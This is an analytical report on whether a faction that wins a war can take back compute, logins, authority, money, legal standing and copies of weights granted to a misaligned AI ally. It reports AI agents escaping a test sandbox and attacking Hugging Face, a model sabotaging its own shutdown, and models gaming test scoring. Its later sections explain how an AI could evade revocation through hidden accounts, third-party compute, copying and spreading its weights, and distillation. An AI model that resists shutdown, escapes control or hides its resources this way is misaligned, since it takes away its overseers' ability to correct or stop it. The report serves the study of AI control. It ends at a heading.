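# Whether a victorious faction can take back compute, autonomy and access granted to an AI ally

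## What would a faction grant an AI ally in wartime, and what does it mean to take it back?

In a war or political struggle between two evenly matched sides, one side may enlist an AI system that it does not trust. Such a system might plan supply routes or break into enemy networks faster than any human staff, which could decide the outcome. In return, the side that enlists it has to offer something, such as computing power, freedom to act without approval, access to its own systems, money, legal standing, or copies of the AI itself. If it wins, it will probably want some of these things back. Whether it can get them back is partly a technical question. It is also a question for the economics of contracts and the study of alliances, because an AI system that expects to lose what it was granted after the war will bargain differently before it.

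There is no known case of a faction allying with an AI in wartime. Researchers have observed AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, and have tried paying one such system. All other evidence comes from models and analogies.

In this report, an AI ally is an AI system that helps one human faction against another and acts as if it has goals of its own. A grant is anything the faction gives the AI during the contest, and the victor is the faction that wins with the AI's help.

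### What an AI ally is made of, and what it might want

A model like those behind today's chatbots is a set of files containing a very large quantity of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust repeatedly during training until the model's outputs score well. The files do nothing until somebody loads them onto hardware and keeps it running. The hardware and its running time are together called compute. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, in as many copies as the compute allows. So a faction can keep the files and rent an AI system computing time, or it can let the files leave its control and have the AI system find its own machines.

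The copies may not share the same goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives the example of two running copies of Anthropic's Claude model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told that the flight should go to Copenhagen. It is not obvious whether these two are colleagues or rivals. A faction that makes a deal with "the AI" may therefore have made it with a single conversation. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, raises the same worry. Most writers treat the AI system as one party, which is a fairly large simplification.

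A misaligned AI system has goals that differ from those its developers or users intend. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives technical reasons to expect misalignment. Developers do not write a system's goals directly; it acquires them in training. The reward used in training may not match what developers want, and a goal that looks right in training may change when the system meets new conditions. Goldstein's non-technical reason is that more power, autonomy and resources will help a system achieve whatever goal it has, and people want those things too.

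None of this requires an AI to have feelings, and "wants" here refers only to how it behaves. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) infers an AI system's preferences from what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that AIs need only "act like they're able to make deals".

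*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists things a misaligned system would find useful. They include compute, which lets the system run many copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems, as well as money, automated infrastructure, human labour and social influence, open or disguised. A faction at war has some of each. Legal recognition arguably belongs on the list too. One commenter on the forum post *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI* argues that AI power is unstable unless it is backed by force or legal recognition. Another points out that once AIs are legal persons, nobody can simply replace them, because that would violate their rights.

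### North, South and the price of help

Take an invented case. North and South are at war, and the war is even: fighting alone, North has a 50% chance of winning. An AI system that North does not trust would raise that chance to 80%. Victory is worth 100 to North, in whatever unit one likes, and defeat is worth nothing. To get the help, North makes three grants:

- a compute lease, meaning reserved time on machines in North's own data centres;
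- authority to run North's military logistics without human approval;
- a copy of the AI ally's weights, on hardware that North does not control.

Fighting alone gives North a 50% chance of winning 100, which is worth 50. Fighting with the AI ally raises the chance to 80%, which is worth 80 before accounting for the grants. North therefore comes out ahead if the grants reduce its payoff by less than 30, supposing the reduction applies whether it wins or loses. If the reduction applies only after a victory, North breaks even at 37.5, because an 80% chance of 62.5 is worth 50.

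The same arithmetic applies if there is a probability *r* that the AI ally turns on North after the war and leaves the victory worthless. North then expects 80 × (1 − *r*), which beats 50 as long as *r* is below 37.5%. A side with worse odds alone will tolerate more risk. If North's chance alone were 20%, and the AI ally added the same 30 points to make it 50%, allying would beat fighting alone for any *r* below 60%.

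These figures favor the gamble because they count ruin by one's own ally as no worse than defeat by South. A government might consider it much worse. If North values ruin at minus 100, the limit in the even war falls from 37.5% to just under 19%. Still, the closer a side already is to losing, the less it gives up by taking the risk.

There is some reason to think real governments feel this pull. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that a race for advanced AI would encourage states to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. They note that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that as AI systems prove effective, states will see greater strategic necessity in developing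 them. Both works describe states adopting AI under pressure, but neither describes a state bargaining with an AI system it believes to be misaligned.

Careful employers of AI would take this step on much narrower terms. *How to Count AIs* argues that even quite misaligned AIs can do useful work for a company-like body of AI agents, provided that their permissions are limited and their pay is a small share of its resources. North's compute lease could fit that description, but the other two grants do not. North grants logistics authority for speed, since a convoy that waits for a signature is late. It grants the copy of the weights because the AI ally has grounds to doubt North's word. North might reopen the terms once it has had the help (economists call this hold-up), or find in peacetime that its wartime promise is no longer worth keeping (they call this time inconsistency).

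### Two kinds of revocation

Suppose North has won and wants its data centres back. Formal revocation is the withdrawal of a grant by order, contract or law, as when a minister signs a paper ending the compute lease. Effective revocation means that the AI ally in fact no longer has or uses what North granted. If all goes well, both happen the same afternoon. The minister signs, the operators stop the AI ally's jobs, and the machines are switched to civilian work.

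The lease and the compute can also end separately. The minister may sign the revocation while the AI ally's jobs keep running under account names that the operators do not recognise. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay on bargains between AI developers and misaligned models, lists "rogue internal deployments", copies running inside the developer's own systems without its oversight, among the moves open to a scheming AI. That is a conjecture about what such a system could try, and so is the example of North's data centre. Alternatively, a technician may cut the power without anyone signing anything, which leaves the AI ally with a valid lease and no compute.

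For North's safety, only an effective revocation counts. North can confirm a formal revocation by reading it, but to confirm an effective one it has to know everywhere the AI ally is running and everything it can still reach, which amounts to proving that it has missed nothing. A faction that had let an AI system arrange its own affairs throughout a war might struggle to do that.

### What researchers have studied so far

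Nobody appears to have published work on this exact question. Mohseni reviews earlier research on bargaining between humans and AI and finds that it mostly concerns whether the two will fight. The review does not mention a human faction taking back what it gave an AI.

The research on fighting is still useful. Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war, in which each side compares a guaranteed share of some resources with a chance at all of them, minus what the war would destroy. Peace should normally be better for both, so war needs an explanation, such as disagreement about who would win or doubt that the other side will keep the terms. He treats AIs as one side and humanity as the other, even when he considers civil wars. He also limits the argument to systems of roughly human-level power, because a drastically stronger system would have no need to bargain. North's AI ally must also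 be in that range, strong enough to move the odds by 30 points but too weak to take what it wants without asking.

Mohseni's result on which humans keep leverage over an AI system comes closest to the case of a faction. If the system can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another, and each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A group keeps leverage if it controls an input that the system cannot get elsewhere. In a computed example, a small group with such control stays better off than it was before AI until the system is nearly independent, even if the system gives no weight to its welfare. The rest of the population needs the system to be well aligned at a much earlier stage. North could be that small group as long as the AI ally can run only in North's data centres, but the third grant lets it run elsewhere.

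Most writing on deals with misaligned AIs has an AI developer as the human party. In Redwood Research's central proposal, the developer offers to donate money to a foundation that furthers the model's interests. In exchange, the model reveals how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research and reports security holes it knows about. The foundation exists because AIs are not legal persons and cannot enforce a contract in court. Most of the money would stay in escrow until society is stable and people have better tools to judge whether the model kept its side of the deal.

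Applying this to warring factions is an inference, and the fit is loose. A developer can retrain the model it bargains with, while a faction may be dealing with a system that somebody else built. The developer's model also works before it is rewarded, so the danger is that people will break their promise. North grants much of the reward during the war, and its problem is taking it back. There are reasons to expect wartime bargains to resemble North's. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as badly placed to judge what humans tell them, given how much control humans have. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon over deals that rely on long-term human promises. If that is right, an AI ally will tend to prefer rewards up front.

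There is very little data on whether AI systems respond to payment at all. Transformer reports an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases attached a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment gives little support to the assumption that North could win an AI ally by offering it resources.

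### Would a misaligned AI side with people at all?

North's bargain also assumes that the AI ally would rather deal with North than with other AIs, and writers disagree about this. Redwood Research considers an early misaligned model that has less than a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future and expects a more capable successor to replace it. It could help either the humans or the successor. The humans have a large advantage because they already exist and can negotiate with it openly, whereas the successor cannot agree to anything in advance and may not share the early model's goals.

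*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum essay about several superintelligent systems of similar strength, takes the opposite view. It argues that powerful parties that hate each other still combine against weak ones, as rival colonial nations did, because they talk to each other far more often and more easily than they talk to the weak. In its parable, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two colonising nations off against each other, but both nations see the scheme, use it as a bargaining chip in their many meetings, and eventually settle at the tribe's expense. Superintelligent systems might do the same through messages hidden in ordinary text, or by jointly building a successor whose values are a weighted mix of their own. One commenter replies that misaligned AIs are also misaligned with each other, and that partially aligned AIs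 would more naturally form a coalition around humanity, leaving the misaligned ones to band together in response.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two arguments concern different systems. The first is about a single model too weak to win alone, and the second is about many systems far beyond human ability. North's AI ally falls somewhere in between, and what matters most for North may be whether that ally has another AI system to talk to. It seems safe to assume that humans would be divided. *More thoughts on the human AGI war*, a forum post that summarises and extends an earlier one, endorses the view that humans would be unlikely to unite into a single force against an AI. An AI system looking for a human partner would therefore probably find one, and so would a second system on the other side of the front. If South also had an AI ally, the two systems could come to terms with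 each other while their human partners were still fighting. In the invented example South has no AI ally, which makes the case easier for North.

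## Which grants can the victor withdraw?

In the invented war, North gives its AI ally a compute lease, authority over military logistics and a copy of its weights. A real faction would probably also grant logins, which the AI would need to use the logistics software, and might add money or some form of legal standing. After winning, North would find some of these grants much easier to withdraw than others. For each one, it would want to know who has physical control, how long withdrawal takes, what the AI keeps afterwards, and how to check that the withdrawal is complete.

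The evidence comes from similar cases. Microsoft cut off part of a foreign military in 2025, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cut off its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) more than once in 2026. For authority, money and legal standing, the best evidence is how contracts, banks and courts treat people and companies, but this evidence is weaker.

### Compute on the victor's own machines

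The easiest grant to withdraw is a compute lease on machines that North owns and houses. North delivers computing time hour by hour, and the AI ally cannot stockpile it, so North can end the lease by stopping delivery. It does not need the AI ally's cooperation, because operators can end the jobs or, if the software ignores them, cut the power. North can also check that the jobs have stopped without trusting the AI ally's reports, because a busy processor draws far more electricity than an idle one. This check gets weaker once the machines go back to civilian work, since the AI ally's jobs could then go unnoticed among everyone else's.

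After North withdraws the compute, the AI ally may still have what it made with it, such as software it wrote or a newer model it trained in spare hours. North can seize those files if they are still on its disks. A copy of the weights outside North's premises could run on someone else's machines, and it is harder to say whether anyone can recall it.

OpenAI's experience suggests that an owner can halt its own models. In July 2026, agents running on its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then halted its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or reach the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company assessed each job before letting it resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August, about five weeks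 after the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced that pause in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

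Stopping quickly is less certain. In August OpenAI set itself a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If its teams could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, they would pause the activity. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the company in November, partly over the September escape. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI detected the escaped agent within minutes on 20 September, but that nothing stopped the training run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this allegation. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the July attackers over five days, or nearly 150 an hour, so a two-hour delay is not trivial.

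These conditions are also favourable. OpenAI owned the machines and the models, and nothing suggests that its models were defending a bargain. North would face a system that had expected this moment since before the war ended.

### Compute on somebody else's machines

A compute lease is much harder to end if the hardware is abroad, the provider has its own interests, or the AI ally buys machine time through third parties. All three conditions were present to some degree when Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025. That case is an analogy, because the customer was a state agency and not an AI system.

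Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in a data centre in the Netherlands. The Guardian published an investigation into this on 6 August 2025, and Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Disabling a subscription presumably takes minutes, but Microsoft spent most of the 50 days establishing that there were services it needed to disable.

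*Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report carried in the Irish Examiner, says that Unit 8200 appears to have moved its store of calls, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the country in early August, within days of the investigation. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to requests for comment. If the sources are right, Microsoft closed the account about seven weeks after its most valuable contents had been moved. North would face the same risk with any AI ally that learned of a withdrawal before it happened.

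Microsoft also had little means of checking. Smith wrote that the review used the company's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and never customer content. He thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. An outside law firm later confirmed the interim findings, but it did not look at the stored data either, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Microsoft had good reason not to look, since reading customers' files would drive customers away, but this meant it ended a use of its machines that it had never seen.

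Lawfare concluded from the case that private companies, as well as governments, may have "kill switches" over state programmes. Microsoft acted on its own terms of service, amid pressure from employees and investors. If North's AI ally runs on a company's machines, North can only ask the company to stop it. The company may agree at once, insist on a court order, or refuse because it wants to keep a customer that pays well. If the company is in a neutral country, North's courts may have no power over it. Winning the war would help North control machines in South, which it might now occupy, but not machines in a neutral country.

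A cloud provider's headquarters may know which customer signed a contract but not who is using the machines or how, even if its local staff know. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, reports a claim that Microsoft's Israeli management had not been fully transparent with headquarters about how the defence ministry used its systems. Headquarters was reportedly worried that some units under the ministry's contract were breaking its terms undetected.

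An AI ally could produce that situation on purpose. It might rent machine time through a reseller, in the name of an inconspicuous company that is able to pay. North would have to discover the account before it could ask anyone to close it, and closing it would not stop the AI from renting elsewhere. Some Israeli defence cloud systems have since moved to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, while the ministry was expected to seek renewal of key Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale.

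### Logins and data

To run North's logistics, the AI ally would need logins for depots, railways, suppliers' ordering systems and perhaps the databases of allied armies. Each system's administrator can close the AI's account on that system. This takes seconds, but some systems issue temporary passes that keep working until they expire, even after the account is closed. A careful withdrawal would allow some hours for these passes to expire.

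Access is harder to withdraw when there are more accounts to find. Suppose North issued 200 logins and let its AI ally create accounts for its own copies, and the ally created another 2,800. If North's auditors have a 99.9% chance of finding each account, they will miss three on average and have only about a 5% chance of finding all 3,000. With just the original 200, they would have about an 82% chance of finding them all. This calculation treats each miss as independent. Real misses would probably cluster, so that the auditors either found everything or overlooked a whole family of accounts. Either way, the power to create accounts makes access harder to withdraw than the logins North issued itself do.

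OpenAI took a step in this direction after July by reducing what Help Net Security calls "standing privileges", access rights that an account holds even when it doesn't need them. Licences that expire automatically would go further, because nobody would have to find them to withdraw them.

Data is harder to take back. North can cut off access to a database, but the AI ally keeps what it has already read, and North can't make it forget without controlling every copy. North can make some of this knowledge useless by changing passwords and codes, and convoy routes go out of date on their own. But the position of a bridge or the name of an informer stays useful for years.

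### What the owner does not know about

North can withdraw only what it knows the AI ally holds. The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence for this, because the owner had about as much control over the machines as an owner can have, and it did not help.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment it meant to keep isolated from the internet. Agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's investigators recovered actions from 9 to 13 July 2026, and the activity inside its systems lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had traced it to its own agents by 21 July, when it announced the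 incident.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. On either account, OpenAI could have ended the attack at any moment by stopping the agents, but it didn't because it didn't know. The stolen credentials would not have been on any list of grants, since nobody had granted them.

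The list of what the agents had touched then grew for months:

- In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the July agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.
- By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
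- In November Bonta alleged that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

OpenAI disputes the picture of secrecy. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it at first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In the meantime, the company had restricted access to the research model involved, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.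 This was an effective revocation for that model, but it could not return the data that the agents had already seen.

Checking afterwards was difficult even with outside help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But it warned that some of the activity was not recorded and that its investigators had used other AI agents to help read the logs, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports. North would also have to read incomplete logs of systems its AI ally had been running, and would probably use an AI system to help.

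The logs themselves may not be safe. METR and Redwood Research announced in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also ran its own tests, setting teams of agents to break out of their restrictions, and found ways for them to escape and reach the live internet. It says the tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

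I'd be cautious about carrying these findings over to a war in either direction.

METR's investigators concluded that the July agents were trying to manipulate the test's scoring, and nothing suggests that they were guarding resources against withdrawal. An AI ally that expected to lose its grants would have more reason to hide them, so North may have a harder time than OpenAI did. But OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for that test, and a faction that kept its safeguards might do better.

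### Authority to act without approval

North can revoke the AI ally's authority over logistics with a single order, but the order takes full effect only when everyone who has been obeying the AI ally stops. Each depot commander has to learn of the change and act on it, and software that dispatches convoys on the AI ally's command will keep doing so until somebody closes the relevant login. Authority is therefore no easier to withdraw than the logins behind it. North can easily test whether the withdrawal has worked by sending a depot a fake order in the AI ally's name and seeing whether the trucks move.

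Withdrawing the AI ally's authority to sign contracts does not cancel those it has already signed. If it signed two-year fuel contracts on North's behalf, North still owes the money, or damages for cancelling. Contracts the AI signs after losing its authority may also bind North for a while. In English and American law, a business can be bound by deals that its former agent makes with outsiders who had no reason to know that the agent had lost its authority. Whether a court would extend this rule to an AI system is unsettled, but an unpaid supplier would certainly argue for it. North therefore has to tell its suppliers, as well as its soldiers, that it has withdrawn the AI's authority.

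Finding someone else to do the AI's work is separate from withdrawing its grants, and slower. The closest real case is the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude.

### Money

Somebody has to hold the AI ally's money for it, such as a company, a sympathetic human or a foundation like the one in Redwood Research's proposal. North can pressure any holder within reach of its courts. A bank can freeze a domestic account within hours of an order. Completed transfers are much harder to reverse, and cryptocurrency may involve no bank, because whoever has the key controls the coins.

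Money is easier to account for than logins because North knows how much it paid. If it paid 5 units, on the scale where victory is worth 100, it can write off those 5 units. But an AI ally can use the money to buy compute on somebody else's machines, so a payment that looks small next to the value of victory could undo the withdrawal of the lease. North can trace the money through the first bank or two, but after that it depends on people who may not want to help.

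### Legal standing

North might recognise the AI ally itself as a legal person, or let it direct a company through human owners who do what it recommends. Parliament or the courts would have to withdraw either grant, and they are slow. Repealing a law may take months. Closing a company also takes time, because somebody has to sell its assets, pay its debts and settle the claims against it. Many constitutions require the state to compensate owners whose property it takes, and this might cover property that the AI ally acquired while it had legal standing.

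It is unusually easy to check whether legal standing has been revoked, though. Legal standing consists of what the law and the registers recognise, so revoking it formally is almost the same as revoking it in practice. The exception is when a neutral country goes on recognising the AI ally or its company after North has stopped.

The larger problem is that legal standing can make the other grants harder to withdraw. An AI ally that can go to court can contest the end of its compute lease, and a judge might order North to keep the machines running until the case is over. A minister who cut the power anyway would succeed in revoking the grant but would break the law. During the war, North might have used emergency powers to override the court, but those are harder to defend once the fighting has stopped.

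### The grants in order

The table below ranks the grants by how sure North could be, a year after winning, that the AI ally could no longer use each one. The ranking is a judgement, and only the rows on compute, logins and data have much observed evidence behind them. Legal standing ranks above money because withdrawing it is slow but visible, whereas money can disappear in an afternoon.

| Rank, easiest first | Grant | Who holds the switch | Time to withdraw | What the AI ally keeps | Can North check? |
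|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute on North's own machines | North's operators | Minutes to hours | Whatever it made with the compute | Yes, from job lists and power use |
| 2 | Logins | The administrator of each system | Seconds per account, weeks to find them all | Accounts that nobody found | Partly |
| 3 | Authority to act without approval | North, and everyone who obeys the AI ally | Minutes to order, days or weeks to take effect | Signed contracts | Mostly, by testing whether its orders still work |
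| 4 | Legal standing | Parliament and the courts | Months to years | Property and claims it acquired, recognition abroad | Yes, from the law and the registers |
| 5 | Money | Whoever holds the account | Hours if unspent and at home | Everything it has spent or moved | Only the amount paid |
| 6 | Compute abroad or through third parties | The landlord | Weeks, if North finds it | The option of renting elsewhere | Rarely |
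| 7 | Data already copied | Nobody North can reach | Not possible | All of it, though some goes stale | No |

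## Can a copy of an AI's weights be recalled?

The table leaves out North's third grant, the copy of the AI ally's weights on hardware that North does not control. The weights are data, so North cannot get them back, just as it cannot get back the other data in the bottom row. Unlike a list of bridges, though, the weights let anyone with suitable machines run the AI ally again, with whatever goals it had. North may still be able to stop the copy from running, depending on how large the model is and who controls the hardware it needs.

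### Why a file is not like a leased machine

When North ends the compute lease, the AI ally loses the machines, because there is only one set of them. But its weights can be copied exactly without removing the original, and every copy runs equally well. If the AI ally hands back a drive containing its weights, that doesn't show North whether other copies exist.

North can check that a file is genuine by computing its short fingerprint and comparing that with the original's. But no test can show how many copies exist, so even an AI ally that had deleted every copy could not prove it.

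Copying is quick, too. Suppose the AI ally has 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte. Its weights then fill 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. One byte per parameter is realistic, since the main model in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has 122 billion parameters and fills about 119 gigabytes. At eight bits per byte, the AI ally's weights come to 8.4 trillion bits. A link that carries 1 gigabit per second, a speed many households can buy, moves them in 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours. Unit 8200's 8,000 terabytes of phone calls would take about two years on the same link.

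Each recipient can then pass the file on. If everyone who has a copy sends it to one more person every 2.3 hours, a single copy becomes 1,024 in less than a day.

North could slow the first transfer by limiting outgoing traffic, but this only helps before the file has left. At 1 megabit per second, the same file would take 97 days to leave, which would give somebody time to notice.

### What a copy needs before it can run

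A copy still needs hardware that can run it, and for a large model the main obstacle is memory. The model is too slow for most purposes unless its weights sit in fast memory close to the processors, and no single chip has enough of that memory to hold them.

Mistral Large 3, for example, has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time (Mistral, 2025). This saves calculation, but all 675 billion must still be in memory because a different set may be needed next. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a page on a hardware calculator, puts the weights at 1,334 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It lists a minimum of 16 Nvidia H200s, data-centre processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each.

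North's AI ally would be somewhat smaller at one byte per parameter. By ApX's figures for usable memory, nine H200s would hold its weights, but ApX spreads a model over groups of eight chips, so the practical minimum is probably 16 again. Air and colleagues put the price of two H100s, a slightly older chip, at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 16 H100s would cost $40 to $64 an hour, or roughly $350,000 to $560,000 a year. H200s would cost more, but an AI ally with even a modest amount of money could afford them.

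Running one copy of the model takes 16 chips. If the AI ally ran 200 copies at once to manage North's logistics, it would need 3,200 chips to do the same work after the war. Controlling chips might therefore limit what the AI ally can do, even if it cannot stop the AI altogether.

It is also unclear how much the AI ally would value the copy. If copies can have separate goals, as in the flight-booking example from *How to Count AIs*, one copy might not care whether another succeeds. The paper adds that a coherent set of goals may depend on shared memory or other things besides the weights.

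A little evidence suggests that some models act as if their copies matter. The paper cites tests by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. If North's AI ally does not act as if its copies matter, a copy of its weights is a poor reward, and North would take a permanent risk by offering it.

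### When control of chips can stand in for recall

If the AI ally needs 16 data-centre chips, North can try to deny it those chips. This works best when few places have them, North or its friends control those places, and the operators know what their customers are running. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for an AI system trying to spread by itself is probably finding reachable, badly defended servers with suitable chips. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have such chips.

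Besides renting chips through a reseller or abroad, an AI ally could get round this by using a smaller model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, suggest that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. Such a system would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, but it would be hard to shut down because no central point controls it.

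Models of up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, managed the whole sequence, but only in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The forecast that small models will reach that level by the end of 2026 assumes they will keep improving at their past rate.

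North's AI ally is more than 100 times the size of the 9-billion-parameter model, so it could not run on a TV box. But it might train a smaller model to imitate itself through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accuse six China-based AI firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok this way. If the accusation is true, some of a model's capabilities can be copied even if its weights stay secret.

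The imitation would presumably be worse than the original at planning a war, but it might still be good enough to move money or pester North's officials. Chip control is therefore a reasonable substitute for recall if North fears the full-size system, but a weak one if a small model could do the damage.

### Weights that anyone can download

Whenever developers publish a model's weights, they grant access that nobody can withdraw. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts these models with closed ones such as Claude, which people use through its developer, Anthropic. When Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned them. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban users this way, because they run the model on their own hardware, often out of the developer's sight.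 Users can also remove the model's safeguards, which Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called "effectively meaningless" in open-weight models.

Mistral Large 3 is one of these models. eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* reports that its developer released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants copyright permissions irrevocably to anyone who keeps to its terms. So the company has no means of formal or effective revocation. Mistral lists the model as deprecated from 31 October 2026, less than 11 months after its release, and directs new users to Mistral Large 4. The company can stop offering it on its own service, but people who downloaded the weights can keep running them.

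In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. Hugging Face had reason to agree. When it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on advanced closed models blocked some of its work, and it used open-weight models to help.

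If North's AI ally is an open-weight model, North gives up almost nothing with the third grant, because the AI ally could download its own weights without asking. North would have more to protect if it had trained the model further on military data, or if the AI ally had built up a large store of notes and records during the war, because those would not already be public.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

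Since nobody can recall weights, most work on them has gone into preventing theft. The standard starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. In a summary with the same title, Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. The report considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states and defines five levels of security against them.

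Theft of the weights can go unnoticed, because an advanced attacker can get in, copy them and leave without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek noted in 2024. North would have to worry about this even if it had never granted a copy, because its AI ally spent the war inside its networks. A victor that refused to hand over the weights might therefore still have a copy to recall.

RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for data centres that run trained models at the highest of the five levels. RAND's researchers think operators could build them now with proven technologies, and recommend them for national security. But they say limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It also seems hard to use for military logistics, because an AI ally that dispatches convoys has to exchange messages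 with depots, railways and suppliers all day, and each connection is a possible way out for the weights. North could accept a less useful ally in a safer building, but a faction with even odds of losing will probably choose the more useful ally.

Guarding the file also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make a similar one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to the methods and design know-how behind AI systems. Unlike weights, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on some of it in a brief conversation. If the AI ally helped North's engineers train models, it may have learned enough to help someone else build a successor.

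North could avoid granting a copy by keeping the weights itself and promising never to delete them, but that only works if the AI ally trusts the promise.

### Could the AI ally make its own copies?

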